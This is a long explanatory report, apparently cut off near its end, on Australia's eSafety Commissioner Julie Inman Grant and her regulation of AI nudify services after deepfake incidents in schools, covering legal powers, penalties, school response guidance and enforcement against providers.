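# Julie Inman Grant's campaign against nudify services and AI-generated deepfakes in Australian schools

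## Nudify services, the school cases and the commissioner's powers

A nudify service is a website or app that uses AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people. The user needs no skill, just one ordinary photo of the person with their clothes on, and the service returns a realistic image within seconds. Its AI model has learned from large numbers of pictures what bodies look like, and it adds a plausible one beneath the real face. The image reveals nothing about the person's actual body, but classmates who receive it often cannot tell that it is fake. It can humiliate the person shown even when everyone knows it is fake.

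Such pictures are one kind of deepfake, which is an image, video or sound recording that AI has made or altered to appear to show a real person. In Australia, teenage boys have used nudify services on girls at their own schools. Julie Inman Grant, the country's eSafety Commissioner, has campaigned against the services themselves since 2025. Her office, eSafety, is the national online safety regulator.

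When the person in the photo is under 18, the output is also child sexual exploitation material, which is material that sexually depicts or exploits a child, whether a camera or an AI model produced it. A student who makes such an image as a joke may be committing a serious crime. The same fact later gave eSafety grounds to act against the companies.

### The school cases

The problem came to national attention in June 2024 through a case at a private school on the outskirts of Melbourne. Someone had taken photos of about 50 girls in Years 9 to 12 from their social media accounts, turned the photos into fake nudes and circulated them online. Police arrested a teenage boy and released him while they made further inquiries.

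In February 2025 police began investigating explicit AI-generated images of students at a government secondary school in Melbourne's north. Journalists reported that up to 60 students were affected, and the school suspended two Year 11 boys. Earlier, in May 2024, another Melbourne school expelled a boy who had made sexual deepfakes of a teacher.

The reported sanctions in all these cases (arrest, suspension, expulsion) fell on students, and other boys could still find the tools with an online search. In September 2025, eSafety reported in *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* that two websites run by a single UK company were drawing about 100,000 visitors a month from Australia. It had identified both as sources of explicit deepfakes of students in Australian schools. The figure includes visitors of any age, so it doesn't measure how many students have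 made such images or been targeted by them.

School leaders had also been telling eSafety that incidents were becoming more frequent. A year later, in evidence to a federal parliamentary inquiry into AI, eSafety was still describing growing numbers of incidents in which teenage boys used publicly available photos of girls to make and share sexualised images and videos of them, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

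### The commissioner

Inman Grant has held the post since January 2017. Born in Seattle, she worked briefly for a US congressman and then spent about two decades in the technology industry, mostly at Microsoft, where she rose to run global safety and privacy policy, and later at Twitter and Adobe. Her guiding idea is "safety by design", which means that a company should look for ways people could misuse a product and build in protections before releasing it. She has said that she first took the idea to Microsoft while she worked there, and she made it an international programme at eSafety. The idea is hard to apply to nudify services because, unlike a social network, a tool whose main purpose is to undress people in photos has little left once the harmful use is removed.

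Inman Grant is close to the end of her current term, which runs from 16 January 2022 to 15 January 2027 according to the Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner* directory entry. She was still in office on 10 November 2026, when she gave evidence to a Senate inquiry (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). The directory entry names no successor, and her successor's role may differ from hers. McConvey (2026), in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, called her the "outgoing" commissioner and reported that a committee might take over enforcement.

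### The person, the platform and the service

Her powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. *Digital duty of care*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists four kinds of harm that the commissioner can investigate under the Act: cyberbullying, cyber abuse of adults, image-based abuse, and illegal or restricted material. Image-based abuse means sharing, or threatening to share, an intimate image, real or fake, without the consent of the person shown. The Act also provides for codes and standards, which are binding rules for sections of the online industry.

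A nudify incident usually involves a person who makes or posts the image, a platform that carries it and a service that generates it. When the campaign began, the commissioner had much more power over some of these than over others.

eSafety can ask a court to fine a person who posts an intimate image without consent, and it can order that person to take specific remedial steps. In the leading example, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo in September 2025 to pay A$343,500 plus costs for posting deepfake images of several high-profile Australian women. He admitted posting them on a website that has since closed. The Act caps the fine for an individual at 500 "penalty units" for each such breach, and the value of a unit rises over time. At the 2025 rate the cap was A$165,000, so the order against Rotondo must cover more than one breach.

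eSafety said the outcome sent a strong message about the consequences of deepfake abuse. How well that message carries to a school is another matter. Rotondo was an adult who posted pictures of public figures. It is hard to imagine the regulator seeking a six-figure sum from a 15-year-old, and a court case that ends long after the images have gone round a year group does little for the girls in them. The civil rules also apply to posting and threatening to post, so a boy who makes a fake nude and keeps it on his phone falls outside them.

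Criminal law fills part of that gap, but enforcing it is up to the police. Making such an image of a child is a crime even if no one shares it. In 2024, Parliament made it a federal offence to share sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, with a maximum sentence of six years in prison.

eSafety can issue a removal notice ordering a social network, messaging app or website that carries the image to take it down. The 2021 Act cut the time for platforms to comply from 48 hours to 24, with fines for those that fail, as ZDNet's *Inman Grant's reappointment as eSafety commissioner comes with new powers* explained. This is the most practised part of the system. By eSafety's own count, more than 85% of image-based abuse material was successfully removed in the 2024–25 financial year, but removal does not reach copies that students have already saved or passed on privately.

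Much of the regulator's removal work happens without a formal order. In the related scheme for cyber abuse of adults, the commissioner issued four formal notices in 2024–25 and made 219 informal requests. Informal requests are quick, but critics object that they let a regulator get material taken down without using its statutory powers or accepting the checks that come with them. The commissioner argued that a tribunal could not review the merits of such a request, but in 2026 the Federal Court held that it could in some circumstances.

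A face swap, a fake dance video or a cruel meme can cause distress in schools without being sexual. eSafety told the AI inquiry that it may be unable to have such material removed unless it meets the threshold of one of the complaint schemes, The Queenslander reported.

The commissioner's powers were weakest against the nudify services themselves. A service typically returns the image to the person who requested it, and that person posts it, so rules about posting don't reach the company behind the service. The Act provided for notices requiring a search engine to delete a link or an app store to remove an app, but Parliament had written them for services that repeatedly gave access to the worst illegal material after removal notices were ignored. They were poorly suited to a tool that makes a new image on request and publishes nothing.

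At the start of the campaign, eSafety had the system of codes and standards to work with. The September 2026 exposure draft of the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) later proposed a power aimed directly at the tools, in a part on removing apps and websites designed predominantly to generate fake nude material.

### Codes, standards and companies abroad

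Industry bodies draft the codes, and eSafety registers them if they give the community enough protection. If they do not, eSafety can write a standard itself. In 2023 it rejected the industry's draft for "designated internet services", a broad category that includes nudify websites and most other websites and apps, except social networks and messaging services. The standard eSafety wrote instead took effect in December 2024.

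A provider that breaks a standard is liable to a penalty straight away, while one that breaks a code is liable only if it then disobeys a direction to comply, eSafety's written order to meet the code by a deadline. In either case, eSafety can first issue a formal warning, a written finding that the provider has broken a rule.

The first round of codes and standards dealt mainly with child sexual exploitation material and other seriously illegal content, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). eSafety's strongest legal complaint against a nudify service was therefore that it allowed users to make sexual images of children. A service used only on photos of adult women would have been much harder to act against under those rules.

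Most of the companies are outside Australia, but Australian law can still apply to them. An industry standard applies to a service so far as the provider offers it to people in Australia, and the Act extends to acts and omissions abroad. The complaint provisions similarly depend on whether "end-users in Australia can access" the material, according to an explanatory document on the Federal Register of Legislation. A company in London with Australian visitors is covered, even if it has no office, staff or bank account in Australia.

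Collecting a fine from that company is harder, and Inman Grant had already struggled to enforce an order against a foreign company. In April 2024 she ordered X, formerly Twitter, to remove footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked the footage in Australia but refused to delete it worldwide, and she dropped the Federal Court case in June. eSafety can demand less of nudify services, because a provider can comply with Australian law by blocking Australian users. The regulator therefore does not need to win an argument about what people in other countries may see, but the service remains available everywhere else.

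### How the maximum penalty is calculated

Breaching a standard can bring a fine of up to A$49.5 million. That figure is the product of three other numbers and does not itself appear in any law.

The first is 30,000 penalty units, which Parliament introduced in the amending Act of December 2024 that also set a minimum age for social media. It applies to platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to keep under-age users from having accounts (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). The same Act raised the penalty for breaching an industry standard, or for disobeying a direction to comply with a code, from 500 units to 30,000.

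Under the general federal law on civil penalties, a court can fine a company up to five times the stated amount. Coleman Greig's *Tightening the law around online content* gives the same ratio for the older fines, with maximums of 500 units for individuals and 2,500 for corporations.

AFSA's *Penalty units* lists the value of a penalty unit as A$330 from 7 November 2024, so 30,000 × 5 × A$330 = A$49.5 million.

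The often-quoted total is out of date for new breaches. The penalty unit rose to A$364 on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), and the penalty depends on the unit's value at the time of the breach.

| When a company breaches a standard | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the December 2024 change | 500 × 5 × A$330 | A$825,000 |
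| From the change to 30 June 2026 | 30,000 × 5 × A$330 | A$49.5 million |
| From 1 July 2026 | 30,000 × 5 × A$364 | A$54.6 million |

The maximum fine rose sixtyfold in December 2024, just as the standard for websites and apps was taking effect. A busy nudify business might have treated the old maximum as a cost of trading, but a single breach could now in principle cost more than many such businesses are worth. eSafety cannot impose such a fine itself. It has to persuade the Federal Court, which decides how much of the maximum the conduct deserves. The Digital Duty of Care bill would raise the maximum to A$109 million, according to Stan, or about double the present figure.

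## What schools are told to do when a deepfake appears

On 27 June 2025, Inman Grant announced that she had written to Australia's education ministers about deepfakes in schools. She urged them to make sure schools followed state and territory child protection laws, including the duty to report suspected abuse. She also called on schools to report suspected crimes to police. She said it was clear from public cases and from what the education sector was telling her office that "this is not always happening".

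eSafety released an updated Toolkit for Schools the same day, with a step-by-step guide to deepfake incidents. Other bodies passed it on. A union for private-school staff alerted its members in July, in IEU-QNT's *eSafety Commissioner urges schools to report deepfake incidents as numbers double* (2025). South Australia's education regulator sent schools the guide in August and called it "crucial" that staff act, in Education Standards Board's *E-Safety* (2025).

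### The figure behind the warning

eSafety supported the warning with a figure. Reports from people under 18 about digitally altered intimate images had "more than doubled in the past 18 months", compared with the total for the previous seven years. Four out of five reports involved female targets.

eSafety shortened this to "numbers double" in its own headline, and so did journalists, as in AAP's *Girls targeted as numbers of deepfake images double*. Taken literally, the full sentence makes a much bigger claim. The Chinese state news agency understood it to mean twice as many reports in 18 months as in the previous seven years combined, in Xinhua's *Australian govt warns of increase in AI-generated intimate images of children* (2025).

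If eSafety had received 84 reports in those seven years, it would have averaged one a month. On the literal reading, it would then have received more than 168 in the next 18 months, or over nine a month. "Doubled" badly understates that more than ninefold rise in the monthly rate. The sentence could also mean that the running total doubled, with another 84 reports in 18 months, in which case the monthly rate rose nearly fivefold.

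Later statements didn't clear this up. In October 2025 Inman Grant spoke of "a doubling" over 18 months, and in July 2026 eSafety referred to twice as many reports from under-18s "last year". The counts would settle the question, but eSafety would not disclose them in June 2025, according to SBS's *'A crisis': Urgent warning to Australian schools over 'nudify' apps*.

eSafety later released some counts under freedom-of-information law, in briefing papers for a Senate hearing. The set that begins with eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026) lists 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images from July to December 2025, up from 25 in the same months of 2024, but gives no ages. The 55 made up about 1.4% of the 3,843 image-based abuse reports in that half-year, most of which did not involve AI.

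These numbers are small beside eSafety's September 2025 description of deepfake abuse as erupting in schools "almost weekly". By October, Inman Grant was saying that incidents happened "at least once a week in Australian schools", according to Mackenzie Scott and Natasha Bita's *Deepfake images app risks ‘harm on steroids’*. The headline of ABC News' *Deepfake image-based abuse happening at least once a week in schools* (2025) attributed the figure to eSafety data, but neither eSafety's September statement nor Scott and Bita's article gave a count. The 55 reports average about two a week from people of all ages, so the claim is plausible if around half came from schools. Inman Grant may also have been counting incidents that school leaders described to her office informally.

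Complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens, and can overstate or understate it. eSafety says students may stay silent because they fear nobody will believe the image is fake, fear their parents will take away their devices, or don't know the regulator can help. A single incident can also involve dozens of girls and produce one report, or none.

But reports can also rise because more people know where to send them. The increase from 25 to 55 came just after Inman Grant had asked every school in the country to report. The seven-year baseline was also bound to be low, because eSafety received its first reports of students using generative AI to make explicit images of classmates only in August 2023, according to its *New recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* (2023).

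A survey avoids some of these problems. In early 2026 the Australian Cybercrime Observatory questioned 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had, according to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a post on the federal MP's website. That figure is higher than the share who were victims themselves because it includes friends, and it covers more than fake nudes made by classmates. Even so, it suggests far more cases than a few dozen complaints every six months.

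### Working through an incident

The March 2026 version of eSafety's *Guide to responding to image-based abuse involving AI deepfakes* advises schools to cover deepfakes in their policies on bullying, student protection and use of technology, and to decide in advance who will handle an incident. Staff who hear of an image should find out whether it shows a student or colleague in a sexual context without consent, then tell the principal. A member of the leadership team should then take charge. Staff should act even if nobody has shared the image.

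The wellbeing of the person in the image comes first. She may feel ashamed, expect people to blame her or fear that nobody will believe her, so eSafety wants her to have a say in what happens next. Adults often try to comfort a student by saying the picture isn't real, which can seem to dismiss the harm.

eSafety says that schools should not focus on their reputation when they respond to a deepfake. Schools may be tempted to protect it, and a school that puts it first has a reason to keep the incident quiet. In EducationHQ's *Developing a deepfake crisis response plan*, a school leader called Villis urged every school to have a plan that would limit both harm and reputational risk.

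Staff then record the evidence without copying the images. Possessing sexual material of under-18s is unlawful even if the picture is fake, as eSafety's handout for parents, *AI-assisted image-based abuse*, explains. Staff describe the material in writing and note where it is, including account names, web addresses, dates and times. If it is safe, they should do this before reporting or blocking an account, because the post may disappear afterwards.

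A teacher who takes a screenshot of a fake nude and emails it to the principal makes the problem worse, even with good intentions. This is an easy mistake because eSafety recommends screenshots as evidence of other online abuse. A screenshot of an account page or a threatening message is useful, as long as it doesn't include a nude or sexual image of a student.

The school next calls the police, before contacting eSafety, because police have the power to seize devices and conduct interviews. The school asks them for an event number, which helps police and eSafety communicate about the case. If a principal treats the matter purely as a breach of school rules, or questions the suspected students at length before calling police, those students may have time to delete evidence.

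Reporting promptly to police can conflict with giving the student a say. eSafety says some young people keep quiet because they fear that adults will go to the police before they are ready. Its guide does not resolve this conflict. Staff can let a student choose who supports her and how they keep her informed, but they cannot promise that nobody will call the police.

The school then reports to eSafety if someone has shared the image or threatened to. The report should say that the sharing was without consent and include the event number if there is one. Police investigate the crime, but eSafety handles getting the image taken down, so a school that only calls the police may leave the image online.

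Students under 16 are below the minimum age for social media accounts and may worry about admitting that they have one. eSafety asks schools to reassure them that only the platforms face penalties.

Schools should not promise that every copy will be removed. eSafety has advertised a success rate of "up to 98 per cent" for removing image-based abuse. In the second half of 2025, however, it sent platforms 567 informal notifications about such material, real and fake, and 75% led to removal. Pornography sites with hidden hosts and no contact details accounted for most of the failures. Much of the sharing between students also happens in messaging apps, where, as Shahriar Kaisar of RMIT University told SBS, adults can see even less.

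State and territory mandatory reporting laws separately require teachers to notify the authorities when they suspect certain kinds of child abuse. A report to police or eSafety may not fulfil this duty. The thresholds differ, so whether a fake image made by a classmate meets them depends on where the school is. eSafety does not set out the thresholds in its guide, but tells schools to read the guide alongside the laws and policies that apply to them.

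Families need to know what the school is doing. *AI Deepfakes are in Our Schools* (Costelloe, 2026) reported that in April 2026, parents of girls targeted at a Hobart private school said the school had advised them not to tell their daughters. The principal denied this in a follow-up article, *The Friends' School denies discouraging parents from telling victims about deepfake incident* (Costelloe, 2026). A Tasmanian sexual assault service told Costelloe that parents might have reasons to hold back, such as a child's age or mental health, but encouraged openness where possible. eSafety says a targeted girl should take part in decisions about the image, which she cannot do if she doesn't know about it.

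eSafety advises schools to describe the incident to other families in broad terms, ask people not to spread the material and give a contact for questions. A detailed email to the whole school could help students find the images or identify the girls.

Finally, eSafety wants schools to hold the student behind the deepfake accountable under their own policies and to encourage steps that stop the image spreading. It advises parents to let their child explain, to talk through the harm, and to help the child apologise and delete or report the content. Deleting the content may limit its spread, but it could destroy evidence if the police have not yet seen the device. eSafety does not explain in the handout how parents should reconcile the two, so it makes sense to ask the police before deleting anything.

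### Crime, discipline and diversion

eSafety has become firmer about the criminal law. In mid-2025 it told parents that when under-18s made or distributed nude deepfakes, this "can be a criminal offence in some states". By March 2026 it was telling schools that doing so was a crime under federal law.

In the same part of the guide, eSafety describes softer responses, including diversion, which sends a young offender to a programme instead of court, and restorative approaches, in which the offender acknowledges the harm and tries to repair it. eSafety reasons that education and accountability can be more effective than punishment alone, but cites no research for this in the guide.

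The students' ages are a strong reason for restraint. Deepfake abuse is affecting Years 7 to 9 especially badly, according to eSafety's *In Focus* (2026), a newsletter from its youth council. Most students in those years are 12 to 15. Under the federal Criminal Code, a child aged 10 to 13 is criminally responsible only if they knew their conduct was wrong. Prosecutors also need the Attorney-General's consent to bring federal charges over child abuse material against anyone who was under 18 at the time.

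Asher Flynn, a criminologist at Monash University, told SBS that the motives behind deepfakes include sexual gratification, a wish to degrade the target, a desire for status, amusement and curiosity about the technology. A boy who is trying to control a former girlfriend probably needs a different response from one who was showing off to friends, although the girl in the picture may suffer as much in either case. Flynn supports both legal consequences and helping young people understand the harm. Kaisar put more weight on teaching students to think ethically about technology.

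Schools often suspend or expel the boy responsible, which removes him from the girl's classroom but may teach him very little. A speaker quoted in Kidspot's *Deepfakes and AI Technology is Here to Stay* called these punishments "a short-term solution", because boys often don't understand how serious their actions are. An expelled boy also usually enrols at another school.

Some responses fall between a school punishment and a criminal conviction. eSafety can issue civil notices to children. Inman Grant said in June 2025 that it had begun issuing them to people as young as 14 who sent rape and death threats to girls, according to the Broome Advertiser's *Australia’s eSafety commissioner takes fight against harmful online behaviour*. The Tasmanian sexual assault service runs an early intervention programme that it recommends to parents who fear their child has made or shared deepfakes.

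Calling the police brings in people who can secure the evidence and find out how far the images have spread, and the case can still end in a caution or a programme. It is harder to tell whether fear of a criminal record stops students from owning up or reporting their friends. eSafety's figures don't show this because they cover reports and removals, not what happens to the students.

### School photos and fakes that are not sexual

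On 28 July 2026, eSafety issued an advisory about the photos schools publish. Between January and March, it received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff. Almost all involved pictures from school websites or social media accounts, according to eSafety's *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat*.

The reported material included AI-generated dance videos, face swaps, teacher ratings and invented stories about principals, so the number of reports is not a count of fake nudes. Much of the material was on TikTok and Instagram. People often suspected current or former students of running the accounts. Several reports may have concerned the same account.

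eSafety asks schools to consider what each photo adds and whether consent is current and covers social media. They should also check whether a uniform, name or location identifies the child. A school might crop the picture, photograph a group from a distance or share it only in a closed space for families. Old posts need the same review, because a photo from years ago works just as well as a new one.

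Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) drew international attention to the advisory two days later. Furze (2026) writes in *Why We Opt Our Kids Out of Online Photos* that many Australian schools are still deciding what to do. Furze, a former school leader who now advises schools, and his wife have opted their three children out of online photos.

Schools posting fewer photos should help most with the staff headshots and class pictures that strangers can copy. eSafety accepts that this cannot remove the risk, because images may be available elsewhere. It would have done little for the girls in the 2024 Melbourne case, whose pictures came from their own social media accounts.

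A non-sexual deepfake of a teacher is often harder to get removed than a sexual one. Outside the rules on intimate images, the legal threshold is higher for adults than for children. In the second half of 2025, only 2% of all adult cyber abuse complaints met the adult threshold. Many of the others concerned material that was merely defamatory.

eSafety later admitted this gap in its powers to the AI inquiry. The platform may also refuse to remove a post that breaks none of its rules. The school can then only use its own discipline process, support the teacher and perhaps seek legal advice. eSafety tells schools to plan for the content to reappear and to treat abuse of staff as both a workplace issue and a student behaviour issue.

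In October 2026, eSafety said it had helped roll out a school-based reporting system to respond to sexual deepfakes of girls. The Queenslander did not report which schools use the system or where the reports go. If schools record incidents consistently and someone publishes the totals, the system could give a better count than complaints, because it would not depend on a student or parent contacting the regulator. It would still miss every image that no adult at the school hears about.

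## Forcing a nudify provider to comply or leave

Disciplining a student for making a deepfake does not stop others from using the same website. In September 2025 eSafety acted against a UK company behind two nudify websites, using an industry standard that had taken effect in December 2024. In 2026 it acted against more services under newer rules. The UK company and the main target of 2026 both blocked Australian users before eSafety had to ask a court for a penalty.

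### The warning of September 2025

The case began with reports to eSafety, which followed them up and found that Australian school students had used both of the UK company's sites to make fake nudes of their classmates. The sites were free and advertised that users could undress "any girl". Their options included "sex mode" and "schoolgirl", and the latter makes it hard for the company to argue that it never foresaw images of children.

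eSafety then had to work out which duties applied. Under eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), a website or app is a "high impact generative AI" service if it uses machine learning to let people produce material and is capable of producing sexually explicit or banned content. The definition depends on what the tool can do, whatever its owner says it is for. A service escapes the category only if its controls make the risk of such output "immaterial". A note to the definition gives the example of deepfake child sexual exploitation material made by editing existing material, which is very close to what the students had done.

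The classification also meant the provider could not stall by taking time over a risk assessment. Many other services must first assess their own risk to find out which duties they have, but the standard applies a fixed set of duties to this category from the start.

eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) bears the date 2 September, and the office announced it on 8 September. The published copy hides the names of the company and its sites. It lists four breaches, each of which applied to every service it covered.

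Section 22(2), the broadest of the four provisions, requires a provider to have systems that effectively deter people from using the service to make child sexual exploitation material, and that disrupt their attempts. For example, a prominent message about the criminal law might deter a user, and software that recognises suspicious words or behaviour could stop the request. eSafety found that the company had no effective system for either.

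Section 22(3)(a) requires the provider to have systems that prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation material. The standard's definition includes anyone who "appears to be" a child, so a company cannot rely on a user's word that the girl in the photo is 18. This rule is hard for a nudify service to meet because it would have to judge from a single photo whether someone looks under 18, and a girl of 17 may look no different from a woman of 19. The section makes no exception for technical infeasibility, although a note makes allowance for providers that don't fully control their AI model. The safest ways to comply would be to refuse every photo of a young-looking person or to stop making nude images of people altogether.

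Under section 22(3)(g), the provider's systems must automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, users' prompts and outputs, and take appropriate action. The warning cited only the outputs. Checking outputs can catch such material even when the service has wrongly accepted the original photo.

The last breach was of section 26(2), which required the provider to explain on the service itself what the eSafety Commissioner does and how to refer a matter to her. The provider had not done so. This was probably the easiest breach to prove, because an investigator only had to check the site.

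None of these findings concerned children's access to the sites. The 2024 standard requires "Tier 1" services, such as pornography sites with user-uploaded videos, to keep out anyone they know to be under 18, but this duty does not apply to the generative AI category.

### Withdrawal and return

On 27 November 2025, twelve weeks after the date on the warning, eSafety announced that the company had withdrawn from Australia. Once the company blocked Australians, the standard no longer applied to it, and it didn't have to fix anything. Leaving was probably also cheaper than complying. The company ran some of the most-visited sites of their kind in the world, and Australia is a small market. A reliable filter for photos of children would have taken work to build and would have rejected many photos of young adults.

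eSafety had spoken of two services in September and now spoke of three, yet it gave the same traffic figure of about 100,000 a month. It did not explain the difference. The third service may have drawn too few Australians to change a rounded total, or the office may have reused its earlier number. The unit also changed, from "visitors" to "visits". If visits is right, fewer than 100,000 people were involved, because someone who opens a site on five different days counts five times. SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*, a report from the news agency AAP, told readers that about 100,000 Australians were visiting every month, which the November figure does not support.

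Inman Grant said she believed the withdrawal would have "a tangible impact" on the number of students falling victim. The complaint counts for the second half of 2025 cannot show whether it did, because they cover only about five weeks after the announcement, part of which fell in the summer holidays.

The block did not last. By May 2026 the three services had a new owner and had relaunched with compulsory age assurance, according to eSafety (2026). Age assurance means checks that estimate or verify a user's age to keep children out.

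The age check was a real obstacle for a 15-year-old who had previously needed only a photo and a web browser. But an adult who passed it could still upload a picture of somebody else and get back a fake nude. Some of those adults are still at school, since many students turn 18 during Year 12.

Age assurance also does little about the breaches that eSafety had found. The main ones concerned images of children, regardless of who requested them, and an adult with a photo of a child will pass an age check. The 2024 standard still requires the new owner to prevent the services from producing such images. eSafety referred to "additional safety measures" on the relaunched services but named only age assurance, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the sites now have the filters they lacked in September.

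### The directions of 2026

The Age-Restricted Material Codes, which deal with pornography, serious violence and self-harm material, gave eSafety a second set of rules to enforce. eSafety registered the code for websites and apps on 9 September 2025, the day after it announced the warning to the UK company. Providers have had to comply since 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Regulatory guidance*.

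eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) automatically places an AI service whose main purpose is to generate pornography in the top risk tier. The provider must put age assurance and access controls in place before anyone can use the service or generate such material, "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable". The provider must also keep testing whether these measures work.

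HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) lists photo ID, credit card checks and AI age estimates as examples of age assurance. Asking users to declare that they are over 18 is not enough. The provider chooses the method, and eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) states that no service has to demand government ID.

The code lets AI services with a moderate risk choose between checking ages and preventing their tools from generating the restricted material. A service that exists to make such material has to check ages, but the code then lets it keep making the material for adults.

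Shortly after the codes took effect, eSafety contacted the Argentina-based provider of a popular nudify service but got no reply. This was itself a problem, because the code requires top-tier providers to have procedures for answering the regulator promptly. In May, eSafety took its first enforcement action under these codes, issuing a direction to comply that gave the company 14 days to introduce age assurance. If the company didn't comply, eSafety could seek a penalty in court or try to have search engines delist the service.

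The company blocked Australians from that service and two associated ones, as eSafety announced in June in *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. Australians can still reach the landing pages, but the content is blurry and nobody can log in. The services indicated that they would stay offline until they had suitable age checks. In early June eSafety sent a direction to another nudify company, which promised to comply within three weeks.

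eSafety's two announcements gave different traffic for the main service. In May it reported nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month as of March. In June it reported 50,000, without naming the month. Both can be true if traffic kept growing through April and May, which would fit the sharp rise that eSafety had already described. It is also possible that the later figure took in linked websites, or that someone rounded it up. The March figure is the safer one to use because it has a date.

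### What each set of rules covers

The 2024 standard focuses on the age of the person in the photo and the 2026 codes on the age of the person using the tool, so their combined effect depends on both ages.

| Who uses the service | Photo of a child | Photo of an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Someone under 18 | The standard and the codes both apply | Only the codes apply |
| An adult | Only the standard applies | Neither stops it |

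Most of the known school cases fall in the top left cell, where the law is strongest. A boy who makes a fake nude of his teacher falls in the top right, where only an age check might stop him. An adult who does the same to a colleague falls in the bottom right. He may break other laws if he shares the picture, but neither set of rules requires the service to refuse him.

The standard looks tougher on paper than the other route, because eSafety can go to court over a breach without first issuing a direction.

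The codes worked faster. eSafety warned the UK company more than eight months after the standard took effect, and the company took another twelve weeks to withdraw. The published text of the warning set no deadline. Under the codes, eSafety issued a direction about two months after they took effect, and the services were gone by June. Two cases are too few to prove that one route is better, and eSafety may have moved faster because it had more experience by 2026.

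Evidence of missing age checks was probably also easier to gather, because anyone can see whether a site checks ages by visiting it. To show that a site fails to stop users from making nude images of children, eSafety needs to know what the site has produced. In 2025 it learned this partly from reports about students who had already made such images.

The 2024 standard also applied to the Argentina-based service, and eSafety did not explain in its announcements why it relied on the codes alone. Under the codes, the company can return once it has age assurance. An age check would not have been enough to comply with a direction based on the standard, because the company would also have had to prevent images of children.

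### Adults who pass the age check

Age checks do not stop adults from nudifying other people, and the codes were never meant to. eSafety says the codes do not prevent adults from accessing legal age-restricted material. That makes sense for ordinary pornography, where the worry is that a child will see it. But the person most at risk from a nudify service is the one in the photo, who may never have visited the site, and checking the user's age does not show whether that person agreed.

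Inman Grant's response has been partly to condemn the services outright. She said in June that they had ["absolutely no positive use case"](S7).

If nudify tools have no good use, they should not be open to adults either, which counts against age checks as a remedy. An adult might use such a service on their own picture, or on a partner's with the partner's agreement, but the service cannot reliably distinguish these uses from abuse.

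Inman Grant also conceded much of the objection. In eSafety's June announcement, she said age assurance was "by no means a silver bullet" but was a critical safeguard, and that regulators need to keep "adding friction" and stop nudify companies making money. In May she had said keeping children out was the very least the companies should do.

This is a better argument, because it treats the age check as a partial measure. The check was also close to the most that eSafety could demand for photos of adults at the time. The government had announced in September 2025 that it intended to ban nudify services, but the new powers over the tools themselves came later, under a 2026 Act, as Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported. An age check is worth having for schools, where most of the users are under 18, but it offers very little to women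 whose colleagues or former partners misuse their photos. As a side effect, some adults may be reluctant to give a nudify company their face or card details.

Age checks may not keep all children out either. Australia's separate age limit for social media offers a rough comparison. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that 42.1% of 10-to-15-year-olds surveyed in March and April 2026 had an account on a restricted platform, down from 52.4% in late 2025, but 81.5% had used one of these platforms in the previous four weeks. Many children use social media daily, which is not true of nudify services, so these percentages can't be applied to them. But one student with access can make images of dozens of girls, so even a check that stops most students could leave a school with a serious case.

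### Where the users went

By June 2026, eSafety counted the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia as having withdrawn or taken steps to comply. These were the UK company's three, the three that withdrew in June, and the one whose provider had received the second direction and had so far only promised to comply. The UK company's three were open to Australian adults again, so the count includes services that still make fake nudes. The Queenslander reported that the number had risen to eight by October, again including both services that had left and those that had introduced age restrictions and stricter standards.

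eSafety said Australians had previously visited the seven services hundreds of thousands of times a month. The figures it gave for individual companies add up to about 150,000: 100,000 for the UK company's services and 50,000 for the main one in the June group. The other three would need at least 50,000 between them to bring the total to 200,000. That is possible, but eSafety gave no separate figures for them.

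A larger problem is that users can switch to another service. eSafety said in May that Australian traffic to the Argentina-based service had risen sharply over six months. If those six months ended with the announcement, nearly all of the rise came after the UK company left in late November, as one would expect if its users had looked for a replacement.

The timing doesn't prove displacement. If eSafety was measuring up to March, the six months began around September, before the withdrawal. The service may also have grown because it advertised more, ranked higher in search results or benefited from rising demand across the market. Even if all 40,000 monthly visits in March came from people who would otherwise have used the UK company's sites, they would replace 40% of the 100,000 lost visits, and overall use would still have fallen unless other services also grew.

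Monthly traffic for all the leading services, before and after each withdrawal, would do much to settle this. A comparison with New Zealand would also help, if regulators there took no similar action, because a rise in both countries would suggest general growth. eSafety has announced figures only for single services at single moments, and it has not said how it measured them.

The withdrawals also depend on the companies' continued cooperation. A country block works only if the service correctly identifies where a visitor is, and the provider can remove it at any time. A company can also loosen its age checks once the regulator's attention has moved on. eSafety therefore has to keep testing the services it has already counted. Its June announcement described what Australians would see on the blocked sites, but gave no figures for how many still got through.

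Journalists and researchers cannot easily test whether a relaunched service turns children away, because eSafety does not name the services. Parents and school IT staff also can't learn from its announcements which sites to block. eSafety says that naming the services could promote them or alert potential offenders, which is a reasonable fear when some likely users are curious teenagers. It could reduce these problems without publishing the names by giving them in confidence to school systems and to researchers who agree to publish only their results.

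## Cutting nudify tools off from app stores, search engines and payments

Forcing providers out one at a time is slow, and the results may not last. The three services that withdrew in late 2025 came back within months under a new owner, as eSafety acknowledged. Anyone opening a replacement can start from an AI model that somebody else has released.

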